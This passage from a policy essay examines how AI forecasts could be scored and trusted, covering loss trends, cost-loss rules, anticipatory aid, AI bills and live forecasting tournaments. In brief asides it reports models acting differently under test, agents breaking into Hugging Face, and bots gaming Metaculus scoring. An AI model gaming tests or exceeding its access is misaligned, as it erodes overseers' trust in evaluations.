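The last row is lower because a tester who wants to know about rare risks would ask about rare risks, instead of spending 99% of the questions on events about which F and G agree. (The standard here is looser than the one used above. By this one, the forecaster who says 70% would need 57 questions instead of 165.)

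Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But 300 events that all failed to happen would not show whether the true chance was one in a million or one in ten thousand. Ruling out one in ten thousand in the same way would take about 30,000 such events.

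So the exaggeration could be detected, at least arithmetically, contrary to the claim that nobody ever could. But running the test for AI may not be feasible. It needs around a thousand independent questions about rare events, and seismologists already struggle to find enough large earthquakes, even with the whole planet to draw on. Rare AI disasters would also share causes, and a correlation of even 0.001 between results would limit the effective sample size to at most 1,000, however many questions were asked.

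A tester could get round this by also asking about floods, coups and bank failures, which have little to do with one another. The test would then show whether somebody exaggerates small risks in general, which is worth knowing about a person who puts AI risk at 1%. But a forecaster could be careful about floods and still be far off about AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the reference class still applies after the recalculation. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relationship with views on extinction.

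No one can score a forecast of extinction itself, either. The tournament's organisers tried to get around this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. It relies on the assumptions that effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. But forecasters of AI extinction have little evidence to uncover, and they can now copy the tournament's published medians. Estimates in a future tournament could therefore converge without becoming more accurate.

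### Forecasts ten years ahead and more

Most of the resolved AI forecasts looked a year or so ahead, but governments planning power grids or pensions need forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s. Older long-range forecasts should show how much accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for that evidence for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found very little.

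Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Others expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's debatable whether a chess computer counted. Precise forecasts could also be hard to grade. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to grade it found two population figures that differed substantially, one of which covered people aged 15 and over.

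Even the gradable forecasts were hard to learn from. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, so a success rate of 50% is hard to interpret, and Muehlhauser rarely found a usable baseline. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies went back to check the forecasts, which probably did little to motivate the forecasters. He concluded that the record doesn't settle the question in either direction.

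Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, took a more favourable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). He had commissioned a study that graded old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did well and Heinlein badly, and Karnofsky thought the overall record good enough to reject the common belief that long-range predictions are bound to look silly. That seems right, but the writers gave no probabilities, so the weight given to each correct prediction depends on how hard it seems to someone who already knows what happened. The study is better evidence that long-range forecasting is possible than that any particular forecaster can do it.

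Muehlhauser thought the most promising data came from Philip Tetlock, who began asking political experts for probabilities in the 1980s, some for events up to 25 years away. When Tetlock published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had resolved, and the forecasts he called "long-term" mostly covered three to five years. Muehlhauser also found a smaller decline in accuracy than he had expected, given that people often cite Tetlock's work for the claim that expert accuracy falls to chance within about five years. Tetlock himself had written that nobody could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

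Many of those forecasts have since resolved. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. It concentrated on things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster as the time horizon lengthened on the subjects where specialists had shown no short-term advantage.

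This is the most encouraging evidence available on long-range judgment, but it is fragile. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even after a quarter of a century, one event could still have reversed the finding, as one would expect when the events being forecast are rare.

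The pattern across time horizons might help officials a little. If expertise gives no advantage over one year, it is probably unwise to count on it over ten. AI experts passed that first check on benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, though only narrowly if one allows for dependence. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, so the pattern may not apply to AI, which has not been slow-moving.

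### When the trend breaks

Most long-range AI forecasts extend a trend, which can hold for years and then change within months. The clearest recent example is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the logarithmic score of those predictions with the sign reversed, so lower is better. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). All the figures come from the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

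Two days later METR published an analysis of 13 of these models. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The difference would matter a great deal to a policy tied to the trend. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Suppose a government had set such a limit in February 2026, 0.1 below the loss at the time. Companies would have reached it in four and a half years on the trend of the previous three years, but would need less than eight months at the new rate.

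It is uncertain how sharp the break was. The fit covers only thirteen models, and the analysts chose where to place the break after seeing the data, so it has the weakness of any hindcast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

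Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own index of capabilities shows a matching change in early 2026. Epoch AI's index did speed up in 2024, but the loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved that year. GPT-5.2's loss was about the same as GPT-4's almost three years earlier. Companies were then getting most of their gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, says that large-scale reinforcement learning also greatly improved his company's models' capabilities while leaving their loss almost unchanged.

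Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But capability forecasts based on loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024, and the capability indices would have given no warning of the change in loss in 2026. After the measures had disagreed, METR's researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of reasoning, which improves benchmark scores without lowering the loss.

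METR's measurements of task length show how hard it is to recognise in time that a trend has changed. METR originally reported that the length of task AI could complete doubled every seven months. It noted that the doubling time might have shortened in 2024, but only six models supported that. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update, later reported a doubling about every three and a half months. A system that starts with one-hour tasks would reach 11-hour tasks after two years at the first rate and 116-hour tasks at the second. The evidence for the faster rate was too thin to justify much confidence at the time when choosing between the two forecasts would have been most useful.

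How fast loss will fall next depends on why the trend broke. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks METR should have considered the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the research and computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. In that case, the drop would be a single leap, and the old rate could return. If AI systems are speeding up the research itself, the fast rate may continue or increase. Over 2027, loss would fall by about 0.02 under the first explanation and at least 0.16 under the second, and the data so far fit both.

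The breaks in capabilities are open to a similar doubt. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread that began in 2024, split Epoch AI's index by company. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The best score in the world is not rising four times as fast as it was before 2024, so it would be a mistake to count the two breaks together and infer that the pace of AI progress had doubled twice and would soon double again. The company figures fit a simpler explanation, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

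A forecaster who extended OpenAI's trend in loss would have looked excellent every year from 2023 to 2025, and would have outscored anyone who kept predicting a sudden acceleration. Both could have answered hundreds of questions in that time, but they would have had only one result, in 2026, on whether they could predict a break in the trend.

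## How good a forecast must be for a given decision

Officials will have to make many decisions about AI before forecasters have enough results to prove their skill. How skilled the forecasters need to be depends on what officials would do with the forecast. Meteorologists have a simple rule for working this out. Aid agencies already release money automatically when a flood is forecast, even though they expect such forecasts to be wrong fairly often.

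### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an event would cause a loss L, and protection that costs C would prevent the loss completely. Someone who protects pays C whether or not the event comes. Someone who doesn't protect loses, on average, the probability p times L. Protecting is therefore cheaper when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss is above 10%. This rule quantifies an argument Nichols made in 1890 about tornado warnings.

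Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, uses this rule to measure what a forecast is worth to a particular user. A user who knows only the long-run frequency of the event will either always protect or never protect, whichever is cheaper. The value score compares the expense of that policy with the expense of following the forecast:

Value = (expense using long-run frequency − expense using forecast) / (expense using long-run frequency − expense using perfect forecasts)

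A perfect forecast has a value of 1. A forecast with a value of 0 saves nothing, and the user should ignore one with a negative value.

Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 show how much the answer can vary. Imagine two businesses that operate in all his districts and lose $50,000 whenever a tornado catches one of their sites unprotected. A railway can protect itself by holding its trains, which costs $1,000 each time. A factory owner has to stop production, which costs $20,000. These are their total expenses over Finley's 2,803 forecasts:

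| Policy | Railway | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | $2,550,000 | $2,550,000 |
| Always protect | $2,803,000 | $56,060,000 |
| Follow Finley | $1,250,000 | $3,150,000 |
| Follow perfect forecasts | $51,000 | $1,020,000 |

Following Finley would halve the railway's expenses, so his forecasts have a value of 0.52 to the railway. The factory owner would lose $600,000 by following him, which gives a value of −0.39. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's warnings, far above the railway's threshold of 2% but below the factory's 40%. The railway's 0.52 is also Peirce's score for Finley. Richardson explains that Peirce's measure equals the value of a yes-or-no forecast to the user it suits best, whose C/L matches the event's long-run frequency.

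A yes-or-no forecast suits few users because the forecaster has chosen one probability threshold for everyone. One such rain forecast from ECMWF gave users with a cost/loss ratio of about 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. ECMWF's probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each user could choose their own threshold.

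An overall skill score can hide how useful a forecast is for a particular decision. The Brier skill score equals the average value to users whose cost-loss ratios (the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent) are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but most real ratios seem to be low. Richardson cites 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02–0.05 for protecting orchards. ECMWF's forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, yet their value was about 0.6 to users with the most favorable ratios. AI forecasts that barely beat a baseline could also be worth using for cheap precautions.

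### Where the rule fails

The rule uses the stated probability without correcting it for past errors. When Brier's overconfident forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it fell only about half the time. A user with a C/L of 0.6 who followed those forecasts would have paid more for protection than they would have lost, on average, without it. There are too few past forecasts of AI catastrophes to correct for this kind of overconfidence.

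The problem is worse when the possible loss is very large. If a loss would be ten thousand times the cost of protection, the threshold for acting is a probability of one in ten thousand, so the rule depends on probabilities that nobody can check.

False alarms can also have costs of their own. Farmers in southern Africa planted less in 1998 because of an El Niño forecast, the drought did not come, and there was a public backlash. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, add an extra cost for acting in vain. If this cost is D, the threshold rises to

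p > (C + D) / (L + D)

If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, a decision-maker should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. If a false alarm also does reputational damage equivalent to 30, the threshold rises to 40/130, or 31%. This calculation still treats every false alarm alike, although people may trust the tenth much less than the first. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* therefore models trust as declining as false alarms accumulate.

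The rule works best for decisions that people repeat, because gains and losses then average out. A government decides once whether to let a company publish a dangerous model that anyone can download, and the company can't recall the model. A ban may also do lasting damage if researchers leave the country. When a mistake is permanent, waiting for more information has a value that the rule leaves out. Counting that value can favour delaying the release or delaying the ban, depending on which mistake would be harder to undo.

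Adding up costs and losses also hides who bears them. A company may pay for protection that benefits strangers, or gain from a risk that strangers bear. Richardson shows that users can measure outcomes by their own preferences instead of money, by comparing a guaranteed outcome with a gamble between the best and worst ones. This allows for people who would pay extra to avoid a disaster. But the method works for only one person at a time. Citizens who disagree about how much future generations matter will arrive at different thresholds, and a better forecast can't settle their disagreement.

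### Aid released by a forecast

Aid agencies use forecasts to trigger plans prepared in advance. According to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), they activated these plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and released almost $120 million. That is about $12 for each person reached.

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) has released $147 million in this way since 2020. Each of its plans sets the trigger, the actions and the money in advance, and covers shocks severe enough to occur about once every three to five years. CERF (2025) reports that its plan for Cuba took effect in October 2025 within four minutes of the forecast for Hurricane Melissa crossing the threshold, five days before the storm struck.

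*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross set its trigger by asking staff how often they would accept acting in vain. Staff agreed on about half the time for handing out water containers and chlorine tablets, digging drainage trenches, and moving food to high ground. They dropped evacuation from the plan because about a quarter of those asked would not accept a single false alarm.

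They also counted hits differently from forecasters. Chlorine tablets last a household 30 days, so a flood within 30 days of the handout counted as a hit even if it missed the forecast date. By this measure, the false-alarm rate at the only local river gauge looked acceptable. But the record covered just 2,014 days, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues resampled it 10,000 times to test how much the result depended on luck. With a trigger of 30%, the false-alarm rate exceeded half in 24% of the resamples. Raising the trigger to 70% reduced this only to 18%. The Red Cross went ahead anyway, which was reasonable because a mistake would probably have meant only some unneeded trenches and tablets.

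British emergency responders were stricter. In a pilot scheme, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisory alerts. The responders said they could feasibly do no more than raise awareness unless at least 70% of alerts were correct.

The aid schemes have no common standard of forecast skill. *Pilot phase Review* (2025), from the international Red Cross federation (IFRC), covers a simplified type of plan with looser trigger rules. National societies had activated five of these plans by June 2025. The hazard occurred in three cases, but in two of those the societies acted much later than planned. Three hits out of five meets the Ugandan limit, but a system with 75% false alarms would get at least three hits in five activations about one time in ten.

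Some triggers proved too unreliable to use as planned. In Malawi, the UN wanted to release aid before dry spells, which it defined as at least 14 days with no more than 2 mm of rain in total. The UK Government Actuary's Department reported in its *Malawi Dry Spell Anticipatory Action Trigger QA review* that forecasts could detect most dry spells, but only with a very high false-alarm rate. Poirier (2021), in *Detecting Dry Spells in Malawi*, suggests acting on observations instead. Hunger builds up over as long as six months after crops fail, so aid released after an observed dry spell can still arrive in time.

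### From reporting duties to bans

Governments considering AI measures can also ask how easily they could undo each one and how much it would cost if the danger never came. The order below is approximate, since a heavy testing regime can cost more than a light approval process.

| Measure | Cost if the danger never comes | How easy to undo | What officials must be able to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
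| Reporting duties | Mostly paperwork | Easy | That serious harm is possible |
| Evaluations | Staff time, access to models, some delay | Easy | That tests reveal something useful |
| Preparedness spending | The money, though some defences also help against other threats | Easy to stop, but the money is gone | That a particular kind of harm is plausible |
| If-then commitments | Little until the condition is met | Fairly easy | That tests will detect the danger in time |
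| Approval before release | Delayed or abandoned products | Harder once an agency and an industry depend on it | That evaluators can tell dangerous models from safe ones |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Lost benefits across the industry | Easy to lift, but lost time is hard to recover | A forecast of where growth leads, and how soon |
| Bans | All the benefits of the banned systems | Hardest, especially if other countries go ahead | A substantial probability of severe harm that nothing milder would prevent |

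Few of these measures would prevent the whole loss, so a measure's cost must be compared with the part it would prevent. Suppose an AI-enabled cyberattack would cause $100 billion of damage. A reporting law that costs $50 million and prevents a tenth of that damage is worth having if the chance of an attack exceeds 0.5%. An approval scheme that costs $5 billion and prevents half the damage is worth having if the chance exceeds 10%. If one forecaster puts the chance at 1% and another at 5%, either forecast justifies the reporting law, but neither is high enough to justify the approval scheme. The government would need to know which forecaster was right only for measures whose thresholds lie between 1% and 5%. The least reliable numbers may well be the shares of damage prevented, which forecasters rarely estimate.

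An if-then commitment doesn't require a forecast of when a capability will arrive. A company or government promises that if a test finds a particular dangerous ability in a model, it will put certain protections in place before it continues developing or releasing the model. People who expect that ability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040 can agree on the same commitment. OpenAI's risk ratings and Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss both work this way. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Like the Red Cross when it acts before a possible flood, Anthropic acted without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

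These commitments depend on the tests and on who controls them. A company can rewrite its own thresholds, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its ratings. Models may also behave differently when tested, or try to find out how they are graded, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

A forecast must also come early enough to act on. The Uganda Red Cross needs four days to hand out chlorine tablets, so it uses a forecast made four days ahead. Freely available AI models are only three to six months behind the leading ones, so a government that learns of a dangerous ability in a leading model may have only that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That may be enough time to fix known flaws in important software, but probably not to replace a hospital network's old computers. Officials still need a forecast for such slow preparations. Poirier's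 alternative of waiting for observations works only when the harm unfolds more slowly than the response.

### What current laws and bills rely on

After the dispute over California's vetoed SB 1047, state lawmakers emphasized transparency more and liability less, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It cites bills in California, New York and Michigan that would require major developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the US government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI.

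Neither state law depends on a published forecast of AI progress. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks. Computing power and revenue can be measured, but choosing them as criteria takes a modest forecast, as it does for Casper and colleagues' proposed register. These laws leave the harder forecasting to companies, which have to assess the catastrophic risks of their own models.

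The draft Great American AI Act (2026), a federal proposal, took a similar approach. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, would count some safety incidents that had caused no harm. This would give forecasters more events to learn from. On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, two representatives and four co-sponsors from both parties introduced its core provisions as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

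A demonstrated capability seems to have changed the American debate about AI more than any forecast did. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in that debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's skill at cyberattacks. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, even though forecasts of such skill, including in AI 2027, had been public for years.

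The AI news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes the three major proposals in Congress as of December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, so they rely mainly on measured capabilities. Deciding that a model is dangerous still requires a short-range forecast of what people will do with it.

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
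- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a model that evaluators could not judge with confidence might stay unreleased.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This relies more on forecasts, because a growth rate is dangerous only if it leads somewhere dangerous before people are ready.

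Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, and lawmakers who accept that delay are assuming that the danger will not arrive first, which is also a forecast. In that time, the length of task AI can complete will grow sixfold if it doubles every seven months, or 35-fold if it doubles every three and a half months, as METR later estimated.

Of these proposals, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, depends most heavily on a forecast. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Evaluators could look for these traits today, but the reason to ban them is a prediction about what they will lead to. The act goes further than the others, and its forecast has the weakest track record.

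### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A forecast that leads to action can make itself false. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an AI-enabled attack has a 60% chance of shutting down a power grid next year. The government has promised to strengthen the grid if the forecast reaches 60%, which would cut the chance to 10%. Here is what the forecaster can expect:

| Announced chance | Government's response | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
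|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Strengthens the grid | 10% | 0.34 |
| 59% | Does nothing | 60% | 0.24 |

A forecast that prompts the government to act cuts the risk from 60% to 10%, which makes the forecast look wrong. If the forecaster announced 59% instead, the government would not act, so the forecast would look more accurate but the country would face six times the risk. Announcing 10% would also be wrong, because the government would do nothing and the chance would stay at 60%, so no number the forecaster announces can be correct.

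The usual proof that Brier's score is proper assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when forecasts do affect outcomes, proper scores can reward experts for steering events. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) look for scores that reward forecasts which remain accurate after people have reacted to them. They can get as close as they like to this goal for yes-or-no questions if the forecast's influence is limited, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes. In their simulations, forecasts were often off by more than 5–10%.

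The grid forecaster could instead announce a 60% chance if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it strengthens the grid. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) sets out how to score such a forecast using both the action taken and the result. If the government strengthens the grid and no attack succeeds, the 10% forecast earns a good score of 0.01, so giving a useful warning doesn't hurt the forecaster's score. But nobody can score the 60% forecast, because the government did strengthen the grid. A forecaster who wanted that outcome could have said 90% instead of 60% without getting a worse score.

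The Red Cross largely avoids this problem because digging trenches doesn't change how high the river rises, so it can score its flood forecasts whether or not it acted on them. AI forecasters can get some of the same benefit by predicting what models will be able to do rather than how much harm they will cause, since better defences affect the harm far more than they affect what models can do. Limits on AI development would still affect both capabilities and harm.

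## How forecasts of AI could be tested

Most AI forecasters with results to show chose their own questions and graded their own answers. In a standing test, other people would do both. Seismologists' testing centres show that a field can agree to such rules, and AI forecasters already have many of the parts needed for such a test.

### A yearly round of questions

A testing centre could publish 200 questions about AI every January, each with a data source and a rule for settling it. About half would concern what AI systems can do. The rest would concern effects that a ministry might plan for, such as insurers' payouts for cyberattacks or the share of working hours in which people use AI. Without the second group, forecasters could build an excellent record on benchmark scores from which officials would learn little about anything else.

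Each question has deadlines one, three and ten years away. If the centre opened in January 2027, then by the end of 2036 it would have ten rounds of one-year results, eight of three-year results and one of ten-year results. The three-year rounds overlap, so they cover only about three separate periods. That is still enough to start checking whether the people who do best at one year also do best at three, which officials should know before they rely on anyone's ten-year forecast. Some mistakes would show immediately, such as giving an event a 30% chance of happening within three years but only a 25% chance within ten.

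Forecasters submit their answers before a closing date, and anyone who uses a model also submits its code and settings. A revised model enters as a new competitor, while the centre keeps running the old one. The AI Futures Project's latest model, for example, estimates when AI will automate coding from three measures: the length of tasks AI can complete, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the settings for all three, and the project admits that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing beliefs. Scoring frozen versions of the three methods against what happens would show which of them works.

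The centre also enters three simple baselines. One repeats today's value, one continues the trend, and one copies the latest public forecast. A trend line fitted to the past year can give a very different answer from one fitted to the past three years, so the centre has to publish the trend formula and the period beforehand.

Forecasters should have to answer every question. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone who wants a low average Brier score should avoid uncertain events. Suppose a forecaster's average is 0.09. A question with a true chance of 30% adds an expected 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 even if she knows that chance exactly, so she should expect answering it to worsen her average. The same is true for any question with a true chance between 10% and 90%, which probably includes most of those an official wants answered. The centre should fill in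 missing forecasts with the trend baseline and publish everyone's full results, including those of forecasters who drop out.

Mathematicians have a good model for independent grading. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems that people had solved but not published. The editorial board ran the systems itself, and about 30 referees marked the answers double blind. The organisers then published the problems, the referees' reports and the systems' logs. Graders of AI forecasts could likewise decide whether an event had happened before seeing who had predicted it. They would not be able to settle every question; Metaculus, for example, annulled 30 of the 327 in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems. A testing centre should list such questions with its results, so that nobody suspects it of dropping inconvenient ones.

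### Scoring a forecast that has a condition

In 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecast dates would assume AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Real progress cannot be faster than that, so if AI automates coding well before those dates, the forecast was too slow, whatever governments did. If this happens later than forecast, the project can attribute the delay to a new law or a company's voluntary pause, so a late result would not clearly show that the forecast was wrong.

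The project could largely solve this by lodging a table instead of a single number. Here is an invented one for the chance that AI automates coding by the end of 2029:

| Computing power for the largest training runs | No legal limits on development | Approval required before release |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 40% | 30% |
| Triples every year | 60% | 45% |
| Quadruples every year | 75% | 60% |

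In 2030 the graders would measure how fast computing power had grown, check which laws had applied and score the forecast in the matching cell. Hausfather and colleagues made a similar adjustment to old climate projections, but here the forecaster would make it in advance and so could not tailor it to excuse a wrong forecast. The project's model could help fill in such a table because it now simulates the leading AI system's training run and can estimate what would happen with less computing power.

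Forecasters should also say how likely the conditions in their forecasts are. Suppose a forecaster gives automated coding a 60% chance if nobody slows AI down and a 30% chance if somebody does, and thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody will. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%, which the centre can score whatever happens. The AI Futures Project considers its conditional dates more informative than an attempt to allow for possible slowdowns. That is true for a government choosing between policies, but a pension planner needs the overall forecast.

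Scoring only the matching cell can also penalise a forecaster who was right. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one. If governments don't intervene, it will automate coding by the deadline 90% of the time on the fast path and 30% on the slow one, so the correct forecast for a world without intervention is 60%. But governments are more likely to intervene when progress alarms them. If they intervene in 80% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, most of the remaining cases are slow. AI automates coding by the deadline in only 41% of the remaining cases, so the correct forecast of 60% would look too high.

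*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem using Covid as an example. Someone who believes that masks save lives might still expect more deaths if a government requires them, because governments are more likely to do so when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if a government imposed the rule immediately and nothing else changed. Policymakers care about that question, but nobody can observe what happens both with and without the rule.

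Conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if a particular decision were made, can be tested in a computer game. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Failure in a game would be a good reason to doubt a forecaster's conditional forecasts, though success would not show that the forecaster understands AI policy.

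### Live tests of AI forecasters

Developers who use AI systems as forecasters have found that the results depend heavily on the test. The quick way to test a system is to ask it about events that happened after its training data ends. Since 2024, several teams have used such tests to claim that AI matches top human forecasters. But a system that searches the web may find a page that was edited after the event and reveals the outcome. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also concedes that it cannot rule out that its own backtest favors newer models. They know more about the news just before the test dates, so they can search better even if they know none of the outcomes.

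Metaculus avoids these problems by running live tournaments between AI "bots" and ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the platform. In spring 2026 both sides answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It also used a separate set of questions to choose the ten best bots, since choosing them on the shared questions would have favoured lucky ones. On yes-or-no questions, each side's score depends on the probability it gave to what happened:

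Bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative average means that the professionals were ahead. The figure for summer 2026 comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Equivalent shortfall in probability | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | Yes |
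| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

The professionals finished ahead every time, but by spring 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from luck. The 95% range for the bots' score that season ran from −4.9 to +2.4, so the bots could have been somewhat worse than the professionals or slightly better. The claims of parity made in 2024 were still far from true of the bots in mid-2025.

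Other live results suggest that AI systems and human forecasters are now close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems took five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup that August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. But live tests can have loopholes too. When some Metaculus questions could have only whole-number answers, a few bots put all their probability on whole numbers. People could not easily do that on the website, so the bots gained points without forecasting better until Metaculus changed the format.

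The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is also live, but its comparison with people is indirect. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 questions, half generated from data such as share prices and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for the difficulty of later questions that they had never seen.

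Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It said the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they normally work in teams. The company has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

ForecastBench's market questions have a more serious problem, because the test shows many of the AI systems a recent market price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. GPT-4.5 then had the best score of any AI system on those questions, so the test had rewarded copying as if it were forecasting skill.

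*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how a forecaster who copied the market price would score on ForecastBench. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of the models' apparent skill came from the price, and their adjustments made the forecasts slightly less accurate than the price alone.

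Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI came closest. Others had singled out these two beforehand, so it is reasonable to judge them without the correction, and on that basis both appear to have added information beyond the price. Forecasters of AI could copy METR's trend or a Metaculus median just as easily, so the testing centre needs to compare them with a baseline that simply copies such sources.

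The centre should also keep its scoring scale fixed. The superforecasters' published ForecastBench score fell by 4.7 points over four months in 2026, even though they made their forecasts in 2024, because the scale depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions.

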